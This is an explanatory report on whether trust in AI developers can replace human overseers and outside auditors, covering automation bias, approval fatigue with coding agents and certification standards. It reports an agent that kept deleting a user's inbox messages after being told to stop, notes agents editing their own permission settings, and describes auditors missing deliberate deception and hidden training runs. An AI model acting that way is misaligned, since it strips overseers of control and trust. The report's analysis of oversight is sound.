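# Trusting AI developers instead of overseers and certifiers: how it works, the evidence, and differences between cultures

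## Who checks an AI system, and what trust would replace

AI systems now contribute to decisions about hiring, credit, medical treatment and criminal justice. People who worry about errors in those decisions usually ask for one of two checks. A person can watch or approve what the system does, or an outside body can examine the system or its developer and certify that it meets a standard. Both checks take time and money, and both assume that the developer's word is not enough. The alternative is to trust the developer to follow rules, whether its own or someone else's, without anyone checking. Whether that could work depends on what each check does and on what people mean by trust.

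### One hiring tool and two places to check it

In an invented case, a software company builds a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and a supermarket chain buys it. The chain receives 300 applications for one vacancy, the tool ranks them, and 20 people get an interview.

While the tool is running, a recruiter at the supermarket chain can look at its ranking and disagree with it. At the software company, someone can examine which past hires the engineers trained the tool on, whether it scores women below men with the same record, and how the last update changed its scores. They can do this before release or long afterwards, but without intervening in any particular applicant's case.

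The legal scholar Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes first-degree from second-degree overseers by whether they have "counterfactual influence", meaning that the system's initial output could have been different because of them. The recruiter has this influence and is a first-degree overseer. An auditor who reads the logs in March is a second-degree overseer, who may get a January rejection reversed but had no part in making it. More usually, "overseer" has a narrower meaning, a person who watches, approves or overrides a system's outputs while it is in use. In that sense, only the recruiter is an overseer.

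The developer fits this scheme awkwardly. If the engineers decide that nobody who scores under 60 gets an interview, and the chain lets the tool run unattended, their cutoff affects more applicants than any recruiter's decisions do. Laux makes the same point about automated fraud checks on card payments, where people choose the threshold and the system then rejects every payment that scores above it without further human judgement. He concludes that developers should have some oversight duties, at least where a system keeps changing after the sale and the buyer can no longer oversee it alone.

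The recruiter can oversee the tool in two ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision that the system prepares, so the recruiter opens each of the 300 applications, sees its score and decides. With a human on the loop, the tool sends out invitations and rejections by itself while the recruiter watches and can step in, for instance to stop a batch that looks odd. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* use both terms, along with "human-in-command", which roughly means the power to decide whether and when to use the system at all.

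A human in the loop may do very little. A recruiter who invites the top twenty applicants and never opens the other 280 applications has formally made every decision. European data protection rules restrict "solely" automated decisions, so a nominal human can be enough to escape them. European regulators therefore insisted in 2017, as Laux recounts, that oversight be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Even a conscientious recruiter is still prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence against it.

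The checks on the developer's work differ mainly in who carries them out. In self-assessment, the simplest check, the software company's own staff test the tool against a list of requirements and keep the results. In a third-party audit, a body independent of both the software company and the supermarket chain examines the work and writes a report. If the chain sent its own people, that would be a customer inspection, carried out in the customer's interests. Certification adds a third party's formal statement that the tool, or the company's way of working, meets a stated standard. The company can show that certificate to its next buyer. Accreditation is official recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent enough for the work.

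Self-regulation means that an industry writes and enforces its own rules. The makers of hiring software, for example, might agree on a code of conduct and enforce it themselves. A company that assesses itself against a public law is not regulating itself in this sense, because someone else wrote the rules and can punish it for breaking them. The European Union's AI Act lets some developers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance in this way.

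A certificate is only as informative as the standard and tests behind it. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes the steps that lead to one. A government passes a law, for example against discrimination in hiring. A standards organisation turns the law into a measurable requirement, such as a limit on the gap between the rates at which a hiring tool shortlists men and women, and sets a procedure for measuring it. Researchers and companies build the test software, and only then can an auditor certify the tool. Agarwal and Nene applied the framework to two topics. For fairness, they found a good deal in place, including a 2023 Indian telecommunications standard that covers both fairness ratings and certification. For AI incident reporting, they found that most jurisdictions lack the legal mandate, the agreed categories and the certification scheme. When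 a step is missing, certifiers have to improvise, and two of them could test the same hiring tool on different data and reach opposite verdicts in good faith.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

The supermarket chain relies on the hiring tool much as it relies on its delivery vans. Most philosophers who write about trust would not call that trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the examples of relying on a chair not to collapse and on the weather not to turn suddenly cold. If the chair collapses or the weather turns, the person is worse off, but nobody has wronged them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as reliance with something added, which shows in how people react to failure. People may be disappointed when an alarm clock breaks, but they can feel betrayed when someone they trusted lets them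 down.

Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Annette Baier held that it is reliance on the other's goodwill, while Katherine Hawley held that it involves a commitment. If a colleague habitually brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers, the eater relies on the colleague but does not trust them. If the two have agreed to eat together and one day the colleague brings no lunch, the eater can fairly feel let down. Hawley's account seems to fit software vendors better. Few buyers expect goodwill from a vendor, but a vendor that promised to test every update for bias and then skipped the test has broken a commitment.

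Russell Hardin's account is probably closer to what business people have in mind. On his view, a trustworthy party looks after the other's interests because it wants the relationship to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes the objection that a party can keep a relationship going while neglecting interests the other side cannot see. This objection applies strongly to the hiring tool. The supermarket chain will notice if the software crashes, but it will hardly notice the good candidate whom the tool ranked 250th. The rejected applicants have no relationship with the software company for it to preserve.

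Trust also usually concerns a specific task, and it covers both the ability and the willingness to do it. The chain might reasonably trust the company to keep applicants' data secure but not to measure bias, perhaps only because the company has no statistician.

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness means being reliable, whether or not anyone believes it. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that public debate focuses on trust and neglects trustworthiness. Pollsters can easily measure trust. In 2007, for example, 90% of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and only 18% trusted journalists. Finding out who deserves trust is much harder, because untrustworthy people and firms have to hide that they are untrustworthy for their deception to work. A survey that showed high public trust in AI developers would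 therefore be poor evidence that anyone could safely stop checking them.

For practical purposes, trust means relying on someone to do what they are expected to do without checking each time. It is unsettled how much checking is compatible with trust. Baier called trust a "fragile plant" that may not endure inspection of its roots. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone trusts a colleague to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car the whole way, which looks like the end of trust. But a parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance still trusts the teenager. By the same reasoning, the supermarket chain could replace routine inspection with trust in the software company and still write a damages clause into the contract, or keep a manual process ready in case the tool fails.

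### Distrust as a foundation for trust

Laux argues that the choice between checking and trusting is partly a false one. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who observed that democracies build suspicion into their institutions. Officials serve fixed terms, courts can overrule ministers, and no single body holds all the power, because any of them might abuse it. Sztompka thought citizens could risk trusting their governments only because of these safeguards, and he called this the paradox of democracy. The criminologist John Braithwaite similarly said that juries have twelve members partly because any single juror might be corrupt.

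Laux calls the arrangement institutionalised distrust and directs it at the people who do the checking as much as at the machine. They may lack the skill, or they may have the wrong incentives. The recruiter may be tired, or may earn a bonus for filling vacancies fast. The auditor may want the same client's business next year. He proposes six principles, which would look roughly like this for the hiring tool:

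- Justification: the supermarket chain shows, preferably from experiments, that recruiters who use the tool do catch its mistakes.
- Periodical mandates: the software company has to change auditors every so often.
- Collective decisions: several people, rather than one, make the sensitive calls.
- Limited competence of institutions: no single checking body holds all the authority, and rival bodies can correct one another.
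- Justiciability and accountability: a rejected applicant can appeal or go to court.
- Transparency: the chain discloses whether a human really looked, and how well the humans perform.

Laux acknowledges that the principles conflict. Rotation protects an auditor's independence but loses their experience with the system. Groups can cancel out individual errors or amplify them, and two reviewers are almost always too few to gain much from pooling judgements. He expects all six principles to help with bad incentives but is less certain about their effect on competence. He derived these expectations from democratic theory without testing them, and he wrote chiefly for public bodies.

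Being trusted is also different from deserving trust. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop. That supports his case only if the human is effective. If the recruiter approves whatever the system recommends, the same reassurance produces misplaced trust, and applicants would be better off being suspicious.

### When accountability does damage

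O'Neill made the case against heavy checking two decades earlier, in her BBC Reith Lectures. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), a set of excerpts from them, starts from a regress. Auditors examine accounts, but someone has to ask whether the auditors are honest, and then whether the people who examine the auditors are. No guarantee is ever complete, so at some point somebody has to trust. Likewise, the certifier vouches for the hiring tool and the accreditation body vouches for the certifier, but the supermarket chain still takes the accreditation body on trust.

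Her main complaint was that detailed accountability distorts the work itself. British governments had spent two decades imposing targets, league tables and record-keeping on public services. Officials often chose indicators because they were easy to measure, and professionals responded to them. Schools had reason to pick the exam board with the easier papers, and hospitals to concentrate on the procedures that shortened waiting lists fastest, whatever the medical priorities. Doctors lost time with patients to paperwork. O'Neill thought that this bred a "culture of suspicion" and low morale, and might eventually make professionals as cynical as they were assumed to be. A software company that has to pass one test of the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates could respond similarly by tuning its tool until it passes and paying less attention to whether the people it ranks highest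 can do the job.

She was just as critical of transparency as a remedy. Publishing more information helps only those who can assess it, and people who know that everything they write will become public may write blandly or evasively. In her view, deception damages trust, but secrecy in itself often does not.

O'Neill pointed out in both lectures that reported trust fell during the years when accountability expanded, and in 2009 she remarked that such a pattern anywhere else would suggest that the remedy was wrong. But two trends over the same decades cannot show that one caused the other. Falling trust may have prompted the extra checks, and she granted that real malpractice explained some of the mistrust. She also gave good reasons in 2002 to discount the polls, noting that most people who say they distrust the water company still drink tap water. Her argument about perverse incentives does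 not depend on the polls and is more convincing, although she supported it with examples rather than measurements.

O'Neill still wanted institutions to be checked. She asked for "intelligent accountability", in which they keep some room to govern themselves, report within a general framework, and answer to independent people with the time and experience to judge the work. By 2009 she was arguing that any such system should both give the party under scrutiny a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence they can use. A system can do one and fail at the other. Her example was hospital consent forms, which protect doctors from liability but which patients often cannot understand. A 200-page audit might likewise give the software company a reason to behave well but give the supermarket's personnel department no evidence it can use.

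Laux and O'Neill both want well-placed trust, and both keep a role for an independent judge. They disagree about what an additional layer of checking tends to do. Laux thinks it gives people a reason to trust, provided that someone designs it carefully, while O'Neill thinks it can distort the work and signal to conscientious people that nobody believes them. Her argument also relies partly on the people she had in mind, nurses and teachers, whose professions have aims of their own that targets can crowd out. It applies to a commercial AI developer only as far as the developer has comparable aims, which an outsider would have to find out.

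Could the supermarket chain drop the recruiter's review because it trusts the software company to have built the hiring tool properly? Could the chain or the state drop the outside auditor and the certificate for the same reason? And would either answer differ between a country where people take close inspection as an insult and one where they expect it?

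## What human overseers catch and miss

Whether the supermarket chain can drop the recruiter's review depends on what the review catches. Suppose the hiring tool ranks an applicant 250th because her CV gives an unusual title for an ordinary job. To correct the ranking, the recruiter must notice that something is odd, judge that the tool is wrong, decide to overrule it and have a way to do so.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having a person present is not enough by itself. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt a list from earlier work of four things an effective overseer needs: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted or drunk overseer lacks) and the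 motivation to do the job properly. A recruiter who has a headache and earns a bonus for filling vacancies quickly may lack the last two.

### Noticing

Faas and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, which leaves under 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases, or on answers where they expected the AI to award undeserved points. These were small workshops about how people experience oversight, so they don't show how many errors a checker finds.

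In its manual setting, Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each did a coding session where, partway through, researchers had swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was comparing people with an automated check that it wanted to make the default. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless, though they knew they were being evaluated.

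*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), describes how an agent's reasoning, tool choices, changes of plan and exchanges with other components appear faster than the person supervising it can read them. Approval requests may also omit important information. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval request was uninformative. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session.

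### Judging

A recruiter who does stop at the 250th applicant still has to work out whether the tool or their own impression is wrong. Automation bias does the most harm at this point. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Pilots in older flight-simulator studies made both kinds of error, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* puts their error rate at around 55% in scenarios where they had information that would have exposed the error.

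The tendency to accept wrong AI advice varies a lot between studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when corrections took extra effort and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified something themselves, then saw the AI's advice. Switching to a wrong answer was uncommon in both groups, at 3.9% for the academy and 9.0% for the public.

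Automation bias seems to depend on who the participants are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and not in four others. Five of the nine recruited online crowdworkers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias tested experts on the sort of task they normally do, and where such studies did find the bias, it was much weaker. This is encouraging for experienced overseers, such as a recruiter who has read CVs for ten years, but it rests on only thirteen studies, and the review could only suggest that a lack of incentive explains the difference.

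The recruiter also needs to stay good at reading CVs. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, and cite early evidence of lost skills and weaker critical thinking among heavy users. The World Economic Forum essay describes a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years without writing any, and may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out. It recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots have. The mechanism is plausible and there's some evidence for it, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly overseers get worse at catching errors over years of supervising AI.

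Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this duty falls on the wrong party, or at least should not fall on the provider alone. The provider controls the tool's interface and instructions, but a supermarket chain that uses the tool for hiring sets its recruiters' workload and training, both of which research has linked to the bias. A provider could easily satisfy the letter of the rule with a paragraph in the manual. Enforcement would also be hard, because a single bad decision can't prove bias, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer.

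### Deciding

People often know about a risk and approve the action anyway. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents about seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. It found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The rate was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

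Developers who knew about the dangers didn't report reviewing more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear more stories and approve more requests. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical or operational harm also reported more unexamined approvals, for six of the seven types. These self-reports from a volunteer sample can't establish causation, but they do count against the idea that a warning or an hour of awareness training would fix the problem.

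Developers who inspected "diffs", the line-by-line display of what the agent had changed, were less likely to blindly approve four of the riskier types of action. Anthropic's usage data may point in the same direction. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it submits to them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because plans probably need changing more often than commands need blocking. Still, users are evidently able to say no to Claude Code when it gives them something they can assess.

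Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, the importance of the task and time pressure, and they warn that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. An employer can make this worse. If the supermarket chain ranks its recruiters by vacancies filled per week, each override of the tool counts against the recruiter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers should know they may override, train on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and face no career penalty for overriding when their employer measures throughput.

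### Intervening

An overseer can make the right decision but be unable to carry it out. The recruiter may lack the authority to change a ranking, or the software may send rejection emails before anyone has finished reading. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

AI agents can act too fast for a human overseer to stop them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text that the agent read, and no separate software enforced it. An approval step enforced by the surrounding software is much stronger, since nothing happens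 until the person answers. A human "on the loop", who monitors the agent while it works, has to intervene before the damage is done.

### When an overseer adds errors

An overseer can miss the system's errors, but can also create new ones by overruling the system when it was right. Suppose the hiring tool makes 1,000 decisions to invite or reject, and 50 of them are wrong. The recruiter corrects 40% of the wrong ones, leaving 30, but also overturns 3% of the 950 right ones, which adds 28.5 new errors on average. The total is then 58.5 errors, compared with 50 if the recruiter had left the tool's decisions alone.

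The 3% sounds negligible beside the 40%, but it applies to nineteen times as many cases. If e is the system's error rate, c the share of wrong decisions that the overseer corrects and f the share of right decisions that the overseer overturns, then the overseer reduces the number of errors only when

c × e > f × (1 − e), or equivalently e > f / (c + f).

If a recruiter catches 40% of the system's errors (c) and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct decisions (f), the system has to be wrong in about 7% of cases before the recruiter helps. With a more accurate system, the same recruiter makes the results worse.

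| Wrong decisions per 1,000 without an overseer | Wrong decisions the overseer leaves in place | Right decisions the overseer overturns | Total wrong with the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 24 | 144 |
| 100 | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 29.7 | 35.7 |

The table holds c and f constant, so it overstates the overseer's value if people become less attentive as errors become rarer. It also treats all errors as equally harmful, which they often aren't. If H is the harm from letting a wrong decision through and K the harm from overturning a right one, the condition becomes c × e × H > f × (1 − e) × K. An overseer who increases the number of errors can still be worth having if the errors they prevent are much worse than the ones they cause.

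In Yan's experiment, human approval stopped most of a simulated assistant's unauthorised actions and few of its required ones. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised the assistant through a day of 18 actions. The task required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 went beyond it, for example by reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94.1% of the required actions. On average, they reduced the number of unauthorised actions from 7 to about 2.8 and refused about 0.6 of a required one.

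But the assistant in that experiment overstepped in more than a third of its actions. If an agent overstepped once in a hundred actions, and people stopped bad actions and refused good ones at the same rates as before, then over 1,000 actions they would stop about 6 of the 10 bad ones and refuse about 58 of the 990 good ones. For the review to be worthwhile, stopping one bad action would have to matter at least as much as avoiding about ten needless refusals. That may be true if the bad action is irreversible and a needless refusal takes ten seconds of the user's time. The tradeoff looks worse for the hiring tool, because overturning a right decision means a qualified person loses an interview.

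### Results across many experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI and the two together. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is in units of standard deviation; 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that people with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both in experiments where people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the meta-analysis in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. People in such cases were also poor at telling when to trust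 the AI and when to trust themselves.

Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the meta-analysis, compares people working with AI to people working alone across 1,955 effect sizes and finds a similar benefit (g = 0.53). Only 171 effect sizes compare the combination with the better of the person or the AI alone, and the combination again performs worse (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This loss is larger than the 2024 estimate, but the new interval includes that estimate, so the results don't establish that the loss has grown. Results also vary greatly between tasks.

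These averages are weaker evidence against oversight than they seem. Most of the experiments study people who use AI to do a task, which isn't quite the same as guarding against its failures. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effectiveness: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and outperforming both the human alone and the machine alone. The meta-analyses test the third, which is the hardest to reach. An overseer employed to prevent one catastrophe a year might be worth their salary even if they lowered average accuracy, but no experiment of ordinary size could show this.

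For tasks where the system is clearly better than the person, the averages support the arithmetic. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives a medical example from 2024. Physicians with access to GPT-4, now an old model, had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for the model alone. In another experiment, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, the opposite of automation bias, and their average performance did not improve either. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that a law that warns only about trusting machines too much will push overseers towards this mistake. They also see a possible defence of it, since a society may prefer some extra human error to a transfer of power to machines.

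Human overseers can contribute more than accuracy. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examined a situation close to the supermarket's, a real recruitment platform on which recruiters could search CVs by hand, let an AI match candidates to jobs, or combine the two. Human recruiters produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation was associated with fairer lists. Fairer lists don't necessarily contain the best candidates, but a chain worried about discrimination would still have a reason to keep its recruiters and give them time to deliberate.

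*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that much of the other literature is conceptual. Very few researchers have followed overseers at their real jobs for months and counted what they caught.

### Asking people less often

If people check badly because they have too much to check, an obvious remedy is to give them less. The supermarket chain could let the tool decide and have an experienced recruiter examine a random sample of its decisions each week. The recruiter could then spend twenty minutes on a CV instead of twenty seconds, and look for patterns that no single application reveals, such as lower scores for people who took parental leave. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight because it leads to changes in the system rather than in individual decisions.

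If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, a sample of 60 decisions has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. If the tool makes a particular serious mistake once in 1,000 decisions, the chance that the sample includes that mistake is only about 6%. Sampling therefore suits frequent and tolerable errors, and even then it doesn't help applicants outside the sample unless someone reopens their cases. It also requires records, and only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

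Under the second alternative, the system handles routine cases and alerts a person only to the exceptions. Yan tested a version of this with 44 of the participants. An AI model let 8 of the 18 actions through and passed the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that overstepped the task. The participants therefore saw every overreaching action, but they blocked only 53.9% of them, compared with 59.6% for participants who reviewed all 18 actions.

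Fewer requests didn't make people more careful, either. A third group, of 35 people, set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting things. They blocked only about 40% of the assistant's overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unauthorised action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. They felt as much in control as the other participants.

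Exception alerts also teach people to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians who worked without AI, with all of its predictions, or with a version that withheld the predictions most likely to do harm. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses something that is there. In a hiring tool with exception alerts, the applicant with the odd job title is protected only if the software flags her CV as one it can't interpret reliably.

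### Permissions that widen with a good record

The third alternative is to start an AI agent under close supervision and give it more freedom as it proves reliable, as an employer might with a new recruit. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, has three levels. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", it acts on its own within the user's project folders but has to ask before it changes anything elsewhere or submits a computation. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The designers found that some confirmation requests had to stay even when a user had switched off routine ones. They had in mind cases such as an agent editing its own permission settings without asking.

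People give AI agents more freedom over time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on Anthropic's usage data, says new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent somewhat more often, which may mean they have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

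How much autonomy developers give agents seems to depend more on temperament or habit than on evidence about what agents do well. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from documentation to security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't use more safeguards to compensate.

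A history of approvals is also poor evidence of safety. If an agent attempts 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and its user catches dangerous actions at the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's test, the user will refuse one or two. The log will then show more than 99% approval, and a system that widened permissions on that basis would do so because the user missed dangerous actions. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers commonly train models on human feedback, so careless oversight could reinforce the behaviour it failed to stop. A record is useful evidence when it consists of outcomes that someone has checked, for the same type of action and the same version of the system. Where there are few such outcomes, it helps to limit what the agent can reach and to make its actions reversible. Wu and colleagues found that more than half of developers' responses about what would justify more autonomy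 were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated check blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. In the test with 1,053 paid testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people had mostly let through. The announcement does not give the share of harmless commands that the check blocked, which the calculation above would need. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

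Based on these numbers, a typical user is probably safer with the automated check than with the approval button. But a user who accepts the check is relying on the developer instead of overseeing the agent. The developer built both the agent and the check, and ran or commissioned most of the tests that show the check works.

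## What outside auditors and certifiers can establish

A cautious buyer might want someone other than Anthropic to repeat its test of the automated check, and outside auditors and certifiers offer roughly that. How much the buyer learns from them depends on what they could examine and who hired them.

### From standard to certificate

If the hiring-software company wants a certificate to show supermarket chains, an obvious choice is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. A management system is the way an organisation runs its work, including its policies, division of responsibilities, and methods for assessing risks and correcting mistakes. To meet the standard, the company has to write an AI policy, assess how its tools could affect people, choose controls, keep records and audit itself.

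The company then picks a certifier. Ideally, a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, has examined that certifier against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which added rules for AI in 2025. But accreditation is optional, so an unaccredited firm can sell a certificate that looks much the same.

Under those rules, the audit has two stages. The auditors first read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready. Later they interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. They might pick three past updates of the hiring tool and ask for the bias tests that the company's own procedure requires before each release. If there are no tests, the company will probably have to fix the problem before getting the certificate. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit makes the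 final decision. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors check part of the system about once a year and carry out a fuller audit before renewal.

The supermarket chain can conclude from the certificate that the software company has a procedure for testing bias and mostly follows it, but not that the tool is unbiased. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on the gap between a tool's shortlisting rates for men and women, and the auditors don't have to run any CVs through the tool. The certificate may also cover only one office or product line, which a buyer can check in its scope statement.

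*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares ten instruments for governing AI, from laws to consumer labels. It rates ISO/IEC 42001 strong on independent assurance but finds that the standard requires no evidence about a system's effects on people. A company could meet this standard, the EU's rules for high-risk systems and the main American risk framework, and still sell a product that benefits nobody.

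A management certificate is useful only if good procedures tend to produce good products. That's plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it in AI. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe an outside assessment they designed to cover both procedures and results. They tried it on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They treat the link between procedures and results as a widely accepted premise, and say that testing it would take long studies across many fields.

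Certification of medical devices has failed badly at least once. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the certifier visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. A patient who sued argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The court held that European law did not generally require certifiers to make surprise visits or check such records unless they had evidence that something was wrong.

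### How far inside the auditor gets

A large AI developer can object that it has no simple factory to inspect and that its most informative records are trade secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what audits could look like for companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best available. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

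Auditors can have several kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send it inputs and read its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of what happens in between, such as the model's written reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives auditors all of the model's internal activations and its weights, the numbers that training produced. Separately, they may have "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, logs, internal documents or versions of the model without safeguards.

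Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on an audit's access, time and methods. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical duration and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
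| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, plus some reasoning text and private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, decision records, interviews across departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
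| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

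The paper acknowledges that its cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice and forecast that AAL-2 would become achievable by the middle of the year. It described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible with current technology. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

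At both recommended levels, the auditors assume that the company isn't deliberately deceiving them. At AAL-1, they take most of its statements at face value. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence, for example by rerunning some of the company's internal tests, but they still rely on the company not to hide whole systems. Such an audit can therefore replace trust in a developer's diligence, but it still requires some trust in the developer's honesty.

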